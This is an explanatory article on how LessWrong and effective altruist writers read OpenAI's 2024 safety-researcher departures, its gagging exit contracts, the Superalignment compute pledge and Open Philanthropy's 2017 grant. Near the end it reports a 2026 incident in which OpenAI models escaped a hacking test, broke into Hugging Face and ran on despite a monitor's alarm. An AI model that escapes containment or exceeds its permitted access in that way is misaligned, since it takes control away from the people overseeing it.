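# How the LessWrong and effective altruist communities interpreted OpenAI's 2024 safety exodus

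## The departures and the people who discussed them

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT. It began in late 2015 as a non-profit, and its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity. In July 2023 the company set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised this work 20% of the computing power ("compute") it had secured by then, spread over four years. Ten months later both leaders of the team resigned and OpenAI dissolved it. At least five other safety researchers had left in the six months before. Within days of the resignations, the public learned that OpenAI's standard exit contract forbade former staff to criticise the company.

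Much of the argument about what the departures meant took place on two websites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and in a newsletter by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

### Readers with a stake in OpenAI

LessWrong is the main discussion site of the rationalist community, a loose circle of people who are interested in reasoning well and have long worried that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, which many of its members think include preventing an AI catastrophe. Many people write on both LessWrong and the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Mowshowitz belongs to the same world and copies his posts to LessWrong. His long May 2024 round-up, *OpenAI: Exodus*, reprints the leavers' statements, the company's replies and dozens of reactions, along with his commentary.

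OpenAI had told these readers that it shared their fear, warning on its recruitment page for the Superalignment team that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and might arrive within the decade. Some of them also had friends at OpenAI or had worked there. In a LessWrong thread that the user simeon_c started about one of the departing employees, a commenter said they had signed OpenAI confidentiality agreements about three times, for a month's work, an event and a talk at its office. Open Philanthropy, the largest EA-aligned funder, had also given OpenAI $30 million, starting in 2017.

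On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that he "was not consistently candid" with them. Two of the four who voted him out, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. A third was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, who also led the Superalignment team. The staff revolted, and Altman arranged to take most of them to Microsoft. Sutskever publicly regretted his vote and backed Altman's return. By 21 November Altman had his job back and most of the board was leaving. An opinion piece in Lawfare described the directors who lost their posts as the safety-focused ones. An independent investigation followed, but according to Tech Brew it produced no written report.

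### Who left, and when

OpenAI had lost safety researchers before. Around the start of 2021, Dario Amodei, its head of research, left with colleagues including Jack Clark and Chris Olah, and they founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's chief rivals. Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, left at about the same time to start his own research organisation.

The 2024 departures began with William Saunders, a member of the Superalignment team, who resigned on 15 February. He announced his resignation on LessWrong and described some of his work at the company. When readers asked why he had quit, he answered "no comment".

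On 11 April OpenAI dismissed two more members of the team, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. Aschenbrenner disputes this. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after taking out anything sensitive. (OpenAI had a similar quarrel in autumn 2026, when it dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information; they told NPR, in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that the real reasons were their outspokenness about safety or their work with outside researchers.)

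Daniel Kokotajlo, who according to TIME had joined as a governance researcher in 2022, had left by 18 April. Unlike Saunders, he gave a reason, saying he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He told a reporter that he had joined with "substantial hope" and then "gradually lost trust" in the leadership. LessWrong's main thread on the affair, *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, included these remarks.

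Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, announced their resignations on Tuesday 14 May, the day after OpenAI presented its new model GPT-4o. Mowshowitz also listed Ryan Lowe among those who had recently left, but gave no date or reason.

That makes seven departures. The Decoder also counted seven in *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*, but it left out Lowe and included Cullen O'Keefe, whom Mowshowitz had excluded because he worked on policy and legal questions. Five of the people on both lists came from the Superalignment team, which Leike had described in an interview six months earlier as having about 20 members. Several executives left in the same weeks, including the vice president of people and the head of non-profit initiatives, but nobody linked their departures to safety.

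OpenAI gave responsibility for the work to John Schulman, another co-founder, without a dedicated team, and spread the remaining members across other research groups. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May, and Sutskever started a company called Safe Superintelligence in June. More staff left over the summer, and Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that by late August nearly half the staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had gone.

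### Two farewells and a reply

When he left, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's trajectory had been "nothing short of miraculous" and that he was confident it would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman and the other leaders he named. He said he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally.

Leike's full announcement was "I resigned." Three days later, on Friday 17 May, he explained why in a Twitter thread that did not name Altman. He had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. He had then disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. He thought OpenAI should have been putting much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, through work on security, monitoring, preparedness,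 robustness against attack, alignment, confidentiality and effects on society. His own team had spent the past few months "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. In a widely quoted line, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He ended by urging his former colleagues to bring about the change in culture that he thought the company needed.

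A member of the Superalignment team told TechCrunch that OpenAI had often turned down requests for even a fraction of the 20% of compute it had promised the team. People also disputed how large the promise was and how badly OpenAI broke it.

Altman first replied that Leike was right, and that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. On 18 May he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a longer statement. They said OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's risks, called early for international governance, released GPT-4 with care, and adopted a Preparedness Framework, its procedure for assessing dangerous abilities in new models. They wrote that the future would be harder than the past, that there was "no proven playbook" for the path to AGI, and that safety work would have to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They said they did not yet know when they would reach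 their "safety bar for releases", and accepted that meeting it might delay products. They did not mention the Superalignment team, its compute, or what would replace it.

### The exit agreement

On the day of Leike's thread, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) reported for Vox, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, that former employees were silent because of a contract OpenAI gave to people who were leaving. She had seen the contract, which forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to admit that the contract existed.

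The arrangement depended on how OpenAI paid its employees. Many received more in "profit participation units", the company's version of shares, than in salary. The units vest over time, and at most companies vested shares belong to the employee for good. Because OpenAI is privately held, employees could sell their units only at occasional company-organised sales called tender offers.

New employees signed papers that set out these terms. One clause required anyone who left to sign a "general release" of claims within 60 days, or OpenAI would cancel their units, including vested ones. A general release is ordinarily an agreement not to sue over anything that has happened so far. Piper wrote that none of the employees she spoke to had given the clause much thought.

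Departing employees received a much longer document. Besides a release, it contained the lifetime non-disparagement term, a duty to keep the agreement itself secret "now and forever", a ban on recruiting OpenAI's staff, and a clause against interfering with the company's relations with investors, suppliers and others. Anyone who broke the main terms would be liable for all the damages OpenAI might suffer. The LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, published on 30 May, reproduced the key passages and took the non-interference clause to prohibit nearly anything that might hurt OpenAI's finances. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, argued that the clause covered only poaching business relationships, and the post now includes a note to that effect.

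OpenAI also gave departing employees little time to sign. Piper's second report for Vox, on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. In two of the cases she reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days, although the onboarding terms allowed 60. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Another employee refused the first version and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then threatened instead to exclude him from future tender offers, which would have left him unable to sell any units he kept. The company's incorporation documents gave it "sole and absolute discretion" to reduce a dismissed employee's vested units to zero.

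Departing employees had been signing non-disparagement terms since at least 2017, according to the Canaries post. The threat to their equity came later. A former employee from 2017 explained in the comments that he had no equity to lose because OpenAI was still a non-profit. In a message to staff, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, dated the equity provision to 2019.

Kokotajlo had declined to sign. He wrote in simeon_c's thread that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company later, though he was not yet sure what he would say. He was still bound by the ordinary confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining. He believed at the time that refusing had cost him his units, which he estimated made up at least 85% of what his family owned. TIME later put their value at about $2 million. According to his Wikipedia entry, *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, he confirmed in May 2024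 that he had kept his vested equity.

### The apology and the release

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. People close to the company told her this was a change of policy. She asked the spokesperson whether it was, and the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman apologised on 18 May. He repeated that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity, but conceded that its exit papers had contained a provision for doing so. He wrote that he had not known about the provision and should have, and called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company. He added that his team had already been fixing the paperwork for about a month, and that any former employee worried about an old agreement could contact him.

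The leaked documents came out four days later. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, which included clauses on cancelling units and blocking sales, on 10 April 2023. Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee that keeping vested units required signing the release within 60 days. Vox asked OpenAI whether Altman's signature contradicted his claim not to have known, and the company did not answer that question. Kwon, who had already told staff that the delay in catching the provision was "on me", apologised for the distress.

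OpenAI also agreed to change its exit terms. On 22 May it told employees that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from the ones they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) that Altman and other executives took questions about the contract at a staff meeting the same day. On 23 May the company wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described those released as "a majority" of past employees. OpenAI made a weaker commitment on tender offers, telling Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at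 the same price wherever they worked and that it did not expect this to change.

In its release emails, OpenAI told some former employees that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement at all, but released others only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who heads the AI evaluation group METR, received the narrower release. She pointed out in a comment on the Canaries post that the original contract allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides, so it was unclear what legal force an email had. She had always assumed that the non-disparagement clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. Another former employee noticed that he could now criticise OpenAI but was apparently still forbidden to mention that he had ever been unable to, and he asked the company for permission before saying so in public. The Canaries post estimated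 that more than 500 people might have signed the agreement. When it was published, five people had publicly reported being released.

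## What commentators concluded, and how it held up

Within a few days of Leike's thread, many commentators on LessWrong and Twitter had decided that OpenAI had given up on safety. They usually treated three claims as one. The first was that OpenAI neglected safety, giving too little compute, staff and attention to risks it said it feared. The second was that it was racing, which meant developing more capable AI as fast as possible to stay ahead of rivals, even if safety suffered. The third was that Altman could not be trusted. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a company could neglect safety without racing, or race under a chief executive who was honest about it.

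Leike's thread supports the view that OpenAI neglected safety. He wrote about compute, priorities and "shiny products", and did not mention rivals or accuse anyone of lying. The evidence about trust includes the exit contract, Altman's signature on papers containing a provision he said he had not known about, and anonymous insiders who told Vox that staff had gradually stopped believing what OpenAI said about its values. There was much less evidence that OpenAI was racing to AGI. It had presented GPT-4o the day before the resignations, but launching a product is not the same as racing to AGI. Colin Fraser, a sceptic quoted by Mowshowitz, thought the company's real aim was no longer to build AGI but to "sell access to ChatGPT".

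### The argument of "OpenAI: Exodus"

Mowshowitz thought people were reacting mainly to "the costly signal of leaving OpenAI", and less to the cryptic farewells. A costly signal is an act that requires more sacrifice than an insincere person would accept. A safety researcher who resigns from OpenAI gives up pay, unvested equity and a say in how a leading company builds AGI, so they probably have a serious reason. One or two resignations might have private explanations, but Mowshowitz thought that so many in six months, concentrated among senior people, formed a pattern.

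Mowshowitz argued that once Piper had published the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements, former employees' silence was no longer much evidence about conditions there. Before May 2024, an outsider could have reasoned that things could not be too bad, because plenty of people had left and few had complained.

Some invented numbers show how much the gag weakens silence as evidence. Suppose an outsider thinks OpenAI is equally likely to be sound or troubled, and that former staff would stay silent with probability 0.95 if it is sound and 0.4 if it is troubled. When they stay silent, Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, puts the chance that the company is sound at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.4), or 70%. If the outsider then learns about the gag and raises the 0.4 to 0.9, that chance falls to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.9), or 51%.

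So the discovery removes the reassurance and returns the outsider to roughly even odds. Mowshowitz went further in places, writing that the practice "forces us to assume the worst", short of a danger so dire that people would ignore their contracts. The argument from silence doesn't support that conclusion. His separate argument that a company willing to use such rare and deceptive tactics probably has something to hide might support it. But OpenAI had used non-disparagement terms since at least 2017, long before it had a Superalignment team. The contract is good evidence about whether to trust OpenAI, but it is poor evidence about how the company treated alignment research.

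At least one former employee who had stayed silent did turn out to be critical of OpenAI. Saunders had declined on LessWrong to say why he quit. In August 2024, he and Kokotajlo sent a letter to the sponsor of a California AI safety bill, saying that OpenAI's complaints about the bill "do not seem in good faith", as Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI*.

### Two weak figures

Mowshowitz counted seven departures, compared them with Leike's description of Superalignment as a team of about 20, and remarked that this "seems like rather a lot". However, only five of the seven are known to have belonged to that team, and OpenAI had dismissed two of those. A dismissal is not a costly signal, because the person did not choose to leave. That leaves three resignations, or about 15% of the team, rather than the 35% that Mowshowitz's comparison suggests. The stronger part of his case is that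 two of the three led the team. He gave no normal turnover rate to compare with either figure.

Some also had less to lose by leaving than others. Leike had joined Anthropic by the end of the month, and one commenter pointed out that Sutskever could raise money for anything he wanted.

He got his other figure, that "over 70%" of OpenAI's most important safety people had left, by asking GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Advanced to rank the ten people, past or current, who had mattered most to OpenAI's work on the safety of future AI. The three lists contain 17 different names, and 12 of those people had left, so the percentage is correct. But the lists are poor data. Claude's included Altman, and the question covered everyone who had ever worked at OpenAI, so it counted more than eight years of departures. People such as Amodei and Olah are also known for safety partly because of what they did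 after leaving. Still, three of the five who remained left soon afterward. Jeff Wu and John Schulman had gone by August, and Miles Brundage, the senior adviser on AGI readiness, left in October.

### Safety-washing or a lost faction fight

Thane Ruthenis wrote "That's good news" in LessWrong's main thread on the resignations. He thought that Superalignment had been safety-washing, and that OpenAI would only ever have done alignment work where it did not interfere with "racing full-speed towards greater capabilities". On this view, the people who resigned had already been powerless to change the company's direction, so their departure did not make the world more dangerous, and OpenAI could no longer use them to appear committed to safety. He was also glad that the company was losing talented engineers.

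Another commenter, who still considered the resignations significant bad news, asked how Ruthenis had been so sure beforehand. Ruthenis cited OpenAI's enthusiasm for commercial products, the events of November 2023, and its reported trillion-dollar plans to expand the world's chip production, which he thought contradicted its earlier statements about safety. He added that the Superalignment approach was just what he would expect a safety-washer to pick. Of these, the chip plans are the best evidence that OpenAI was racing.

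In a longer reply, one commenter argued that OpenAI was made up of factions with different motives, and that Superalignment probably came about because the safety faction wanted it and Altman's faction also wanted it, tolerated it, or saw some public-relations value in it. The commenter reasoned that a company interested only in appearances would have spent its money on lobbying and marketing, and would have courted policymakers, few of whom had heard of Superalignment, rather than "the median LessWrong user". It also would not have published good but obscure research on governance. The commenter agreed that OpenAI was drifting towards safety-washing. They blamed the prospect of profit, Microsoft and the safety faction's loss of power, and thought a different outcome in the board fight could have changed the company's course.

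Ruthenis said this was basically his model too. He argued that if one faction can drive out the other and then cut the alignment work, the loser is "a rounding error" and one may as well describe the company by the winner's values. He also thought safety-washing could be far-sighted, because a company that expected the government to try to ban or nationalise AGI research one day would want a long record of taking the danger seriously. He read Altman's frank talk to Congress about risk as a way of building that record.

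The simplification works well enough for predicting what OpenAI would do the following month, but poorly for judging whether another board or a law could have changed the outcome, which was the point in dispute. His reading of the Congress testimony is also hard to test, because it would have counted against Altman as well if he had played down the risks. Sutskever, one of the two people who led the supposed public-relations exercise, had voted to remove Altman, which makes much more sense if the factions were real.

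### Milder readings

Some people thought the resignations were only fallout from the board dispute. Sutskever had tried to remove Altman and lost, Leike was his ally, and Bloomberg reported that Sutskever's exit was the last straw for Leike. Mowshowitz accepted that this could explain those two departures taken alone, and based his argument on the others. The explanation fits Sutskever, whose farewell praised the leadership, but it fits Leike less well, since he described a long disagreement over priorities. Kokotajlo told Goldman that his own doubts began before the board dispute, although its outcome "sealed the deal".

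Others thought OpenAI might just be changing its research priorities. A Twitter user called Gallabytes disliked one of the Superalignment team's main ideas, "weak to strong generalization" (using a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one), and was happy to see the resources go elsewhere. Mowshowitz agreed that the idea would fail on much more capable systems, but he expected it to help with GPT-5, so he thought cutting the work was bad for both business and safety. OpenAI did reorganize its teams. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a member of the Superalignment team, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that the company was splitting the team up and merging it into others. He also wrote that Leike's resignation had come as a shock, which suggests that the two sides had not calmly agreed on a new research plan.

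A Twitter user called Mason called the affair "a nothingburger", arguing that anyone who believed humanity was in imminent danger would break their agreements and say so rather than post a cryptic tweet. Mowshowitz replied that people who are worried about AI cannot win, because they are told they aren't really worried if they don't wreck their lives over it and called idiots if they do. He accepted that someone who expected a specific development to destroy humanity soon would probably speak out, so the silence was some evidence against that. But his own fear was that OpenAI would handle AGI badly at some unknown later date, and a person who shares that fear has no obvious moment to speak out at such personal cost.

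Arthur Breitman's guess lay between these positions. He thought OpenAI's priorities had shifted and its safety teams were no longer getting staff or chips, which he called "still bad". He had low confidence in the guess but thought it was close to the best that outsiders could make. It attributes the departures to neglect, not to a race or an imminent catastrophe, and it fits what people knew in May 2024 better than the stronger readings do.

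### The compute commitment

Mowshowitz called the broken compute promise "a very bad sign". He understood it as 20% of OpenAI's current compute for the Superalignment team, but OpenAI's wording in July 2023 was looser. The company dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to superintelligence alignment over the next four years, called the team its "chief basic research bet", and expected many other teams to contribute. OpenAI could therefore turn down the team's requests for years and still keep its literal promise by spending the compute before July 2027. TechCrunch's source said OpenAI often turned down those requests.

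Zack Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments on LessWrong, was puzzled that anyone had thought the promise was a big one. Companies' compute was growing exponentially, so a fifth of what OpenAI had in 2023 might be very little by 2027. If OpenAI's total compute grew 4.2-fold a year, it would be about 311 times as large after four years, and 20% of the 2023 stock would be about 0.06% of the 2027 stock. That growth rate is an estimate for leading AI training runs, however, and a company's total compute may grow more slowly. If it only doubled each year, the promised share would still shrink to 1.25%.

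OpenAI did not say when it meant to deliver the compute, and Leike's team needed it early. Delivering it in the first year would have been a real sacrifice, because product teams and researchers building new models wanted the same chips, but by the fourth year the company could have spared it easily.

Later in 2024 OpenAI described the promise differently to US senators. It wrote that it had committed at least 20% to "AI safety" over "a multi-year period", and that it had always meant this to cover safety efforts across the company. Work to stop ChatGPT from producing hate speech would count under that description, but not under the original one, which was about superintelligence. The refused requests are evidence of neglect, and the rewording is evidence about whether OpenAI can be trusted, but neither shows that it spent the compute on racing.

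### Evidence since May 2024

Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained by late August 2024. Goldman named eight who had left since May, including Schulman, who had taken over Leike's responsibilities only that spring. Her eight and Mowshowitz's seven make 15, close to the 14 departures that Kokotajlo's estimate implies. Kokotajlo is a critic and the figures are his own, but they are a better measure of the exodus than a comparison with one team of 20. He did not think the departures were coordinated, describing them as "people sort of individually giving up", and he could not speak for everyone's reasons. He also said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

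Altman attributed the departures to growth in his January 2025 essay *Reflections*: "Teams tend to turn over as they scale, and OpenAI scales really fast." Mowshowitz conceded in *OpenAI #10* (2025) that some turnover was inevitable, but replied that growth did not explain why OpenAI had lost almost all of its high-level safety researchers in particular.

An engineer's memoir allows a rough estimate of the missing turnover rate. Calvin French-Owen joined OpenAI in May 2024, when it had a little over 1,000 staff, and published *Reflections on OpenAI* in July 2025, three weeks after leaving. A year after he joined, the company had more than 3,000 people and he was in the top 30% by tenure. About 900 people had therefore been there longer than he had, which suggests that somewhat more than a tenth of the older staff had left in a year. The numbers are rounded, and the period does not quite match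 that of the safety departures. But even twice that rate would be far below the loss of nearly half the AGI safety staff in eight months, and growth alone does not explain the difference.

French-Owen himself thought that readers of Mowshowitz or LessWrong had the wrong impression. He wrote that safety was "actually more of a thing than you might guess" and that many people worked on it. He saw more of them working on practical risks, such as abuse, self-harm and bioweapons, than on theoretical ones, such as power-seeking AI. Some people did work on the theoretical risks, but he wrote that "it's not the focus".

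French-Owen's memoir shows that OpenAI did safety work, but it supports Leike's complaint, which was mostly about preparing for more powerful systems. An OpenAI employee's comment in a LessWrong discussion of the memoir also supports his complaint. The employee wrote that the company had published most of its research on extinction risk and that "there just isn't that much". This employee had never met resistance to publishing such work, but a former colleague had on several projects.

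The memoir is more useful on racing. French-Owen's team built Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in seven weeks of late nights and weekends "because every week counted", and staff watched Meta, Google and Anthropic closely. This was a race over products, and he does not describe anyone overriding a safety concern to win it. He also thought everyone he met there was trying to do the right thing.

Later evidence mostly weakened the case for trusting Altman. In an interview published around the time of his essay, he said some directors had been unhappy with how he "tried to get them off the board", though he denied being sneaky. Mowshowitz took this as an admission that Altman had tried to remove several directors, not only Toner. In July 2025 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern noted that OpenAI had still not given up its power to stop former staff from ever selling their vested equity.

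David Robinson's resignation in autumn 2026 provided stronger evidence of haste. He had been at OpenAI for three and a half years, including the whole exodus. By his own account, he had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. He argued in The Atlantic that the company's fast-paced culture made failures more likely, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and then fixing the problems "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures were growing as the systems became more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the passage and OpenAI's reply that it continues to improve its safety measures.

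Robinson cited an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI tightened its safeguards, but they soon failed again. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay, the monitoring system raised an alarm but did not stop the model, and someone ended the training run by hand two and a half hours later. Robinson attributed the trial-and-error approach to Silicon Valley's optimism that it can fix whatever breaks. He wrote that staff were too busy sprinting to consider major changes, and that he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. His criticism is close to Leike's complaint about culture, though Robinson had no part in the quarrels of 2023.

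Yet OpenAI also paused training, which Ruthenis's theory would not predict. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which describes this second pause, also introduced safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe) and a review before each model moves from research to staff use and then to release. A company that allowed safety work only where it did not slow the race would not have stopped its frontier training for 11 days. But 11 days is a short delay, and both pauses followed failures, which is how Robinson said the company operates.

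The idea that OpenAI had rival factions has held up better than the idea that its safety efforts were pure safety-washing. On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. All three chatbots Mowshowitz consulted had ranked him among OpenAI's top three safety people. Christiano also sits on the foundation's safety committee, which, according to 华尔街见闻, has the final say on safety decisions. When he joined, he warned that the rapid acceleration of AI could lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future.

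## Second thoughts about the $30 million grant

Christiano's appointment revived a strategy that Open Philanthropy had tried nine years earlier, when it gave OpenAI $30 million and got a seat on the board. After the exodus, LessWrong users argued over whether the grant had been a mistake and whether the people behind it should still be making decisions about AI safety.

### What Open Philanthropy hoped to get

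In its public explanation of the grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) promised OpenAI, then a non-profit, $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other director. Open Philanthropy expected the main benefits to come from this partnership, though it thought the money would probably do some good by itself. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a larger, unrestricted grant.

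Open Philanthropy argued that if AI transformed the world within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk, and that a funder already close to the company could respond to whatever happened. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and press for alignment research, policy analysis and basic research. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

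Some LessWrong readers objected to the grant straight away, in 2017 comments on an essay by Ben Hoffman that accused effective altruist organisations of vouching for one another. One commenter wrote that people were pleased Open Philanthropy was taking AI risk seriously, but wanted the money to go to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older AI safety group, and distrusted Karnofsky's judgement about AI. Another inferred that Open Philanthropy must think badly of OpenAI's leaders if it would spend millions to put Karnofsky among them, but it had called them "highly value-aligned with us". Neither commenter predicted that commercial pressure would change OpenAI.

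### Fowler's criticism

In May 2024 the LessWrong user Stephen Fowler argued that this change had been predictable. Companies and individuals rarely turn down huge profits and power, he wrote, so a funder should distrust altruistic promises that would later require them to give these up. He concluded that nobody involved in recommending the grant should be allowed "anywhere near AI Safety decision making in the future", and named Karnofsky and Christiano.

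Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that the grant was meant to gain influence at OpenAI, not to speed up its progress. He said Fowler would have to show that the grant was obviously a bad bet in 2017, not just that OpenAI was bad.

Fowler then gave his reasons. The board had failed to get rid of Altman, the partnership had helped OpenAI to look safe, and it had probably encouraged people to work there. Above all, Open Philanthropy had given money to an organisation whose stated goal was to build AGI, and had perhaps brought AGI closer. He also listed other uses for $30 million, such as running MIRI for roughly a decade or saving about 1,300 children. (He undersold the last one. At around $5,000 per life, a common estimate for the best global health charities, the money would have saved about 6,000.)

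He also withdrew the charge that Open Philanthropy had taken the idea of open-source AGI seriously. Another commenter quoted a passage in which Open Philanthropy said it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely. It wrote that this approach might reduce risk or increase it. Fowler agreed that the wording could be a polite way of playing the idea down.

Others pointed out that OpenAI was a non-profit in 2017, so the profit motive was less obvious then than it is now. That is fair, but it is a weak defence of the whole strategy, because non-profits can also seek money and power, and OpenAI created its profit-making arm only two years into the grant. One critic said they had been predicting since 2018 that incentives and conflicts of interest would defeat efforts to work with AI companies from the inside.

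### How much the money mattered

Open Philanthropy's grant was a lot of money for OpenAI at the time. Fowler found that OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its functional expenses. Its total expenses were therefore about $32 million, and the grant's $10 million a year would have covered nearly a third of them. Elon Musk, the main early funder, gave about $38 million in all, according to PBS (2026), and Open Philanthropy pledged almost four-fifths as much.

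In 2019, while the grant was still running, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, about 33 times the entire grant. So the grant could have been decisive only if, without it, OpenAI would have failed to reach that deal or would have reached it much later.

Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's giving, discussed the grant on the EA Forum after rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round and created the for-profit company sooner, or its other donors would have given more. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have got started at "effectively 0%". He even hoped that Open Philanthropy's involvement had slowed AI down.

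A forum user objected that research at the frontier is a gamble, comparing it to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with perhaps a 1% chance each time of a result that would impress a large investor. Three years of spending at the 2017 rate would pay for about 95 draws and give a 62% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^95). Without the grant, there would be 65 draws and a 48% chance. The dispute therefore depends on whether OpenAI could also have used the $1 billion that its founders had announced. If it could, the grant would have made almost no difference, because success would have been almost certain without it.

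Moskovitz thought that OpenAI could have drawn on those pledges. Musk gave $38 million, which suggests that they were worth much less than advertised. Moskovitz argues more convincingly that, to survive, OpenAI needed only someone willing to replace the $30 million at some valuation, not a billion-dollar result. Given its staff and backers, it would probably have found that person. He is defending his own money, but the grant was more likely convenient for OpenAI than necessary to its success.

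### What became of the board seat

The case for the grant therefore depends on what the seat achieved. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, reportedly because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined that year and stayed until late 2023, according to Hetzner (2024). It is speculation that Karnofsky handed her the seat, though some commenters write as if he did. One writer guessed that he might have endorsed her, and forum users believed that Open Philanthropy had no formal seat after he left.

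Toner lost her seat after the board tried and failed to remove Altman. One LessWrong commenter thought $30 million still seemed a reasonable price for a board seat at the future leader in AGI, and that the real mistake was failing to keep the seat. About half the board had seemed to care about AI safety at the start of 2023, but none of those directors remained a year later.

Open Philanthropy probably could not have kept the seat on the terms it had. The grant ran for three years, and a forum user was fairly confident that the arrangement never bound later boards. A permanent right to appoint a director would have been more valuable, but even that might not have been enough, since the directors had the votes to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and still could not make the decision last. Shlegeris replied that prediction markets had briefly indicated Altman might stay out, so nobody should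 treat the failure as inevitable. Fowler said this shifted his view slightly.

Toner's testimony in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, which went to trial in spring 2026, raises another doubt. According to the Daily Journal, she said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media and that she was used to directors not being informed. A director who hears about the main product this way can't do much to oversee it. But she was describing her own time on the board, and Karnofsky may have been better informed when OpenAI was smaller and he was visiting every week.

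Little is known about what Karnofsky did with that access. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and had encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. Another forum user remembered Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, saying that the seat had led to good changes but that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing them. Outsiders can't check this second-hand account.

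For a while, public evidence also seemed to support the grant. When OpenAI announced the compute commitment in July 2023, an EA Forum user wrote that the grant had already been worthwhile. Ten months later, the team that was supposed to get the compute no longer existed.

### Karnofsky's answer and the missing review

Karnofsky had defended the grant before the exodus. In *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about gifts that might do harm, and mentioned OpenAI. Karnofsky accepted that faster AI progress was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than the company that would otherwise have taken its place. He added that the grant was a separate matter, because much of its purpose was to give Open Philanthropy a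 part in OpenAI's early decisions. The transcript garbles the sentence in which he ranked it among Open Philanthropy's grants, so his overall view is unclear, though he did not accept that it had done net harm.

Open Philanthropy had planned to review the grant informally each year and, if it was considering renewal, more thoroughly after three years. It would ask whether OpenAI had become "a significant positive force" for reducing risk, or whether the partnership was helping it to become one. An EA Forum user later searched for the three-year review and couldn't find it, and nobody who replied could point to one. The user also found no further grants to OpenAI and suspected that Open Philanthropy had answered no. Microsoft's $1 billion investment explains the lack of further grants equally well, since OpenAI no longer needed a charity's money.

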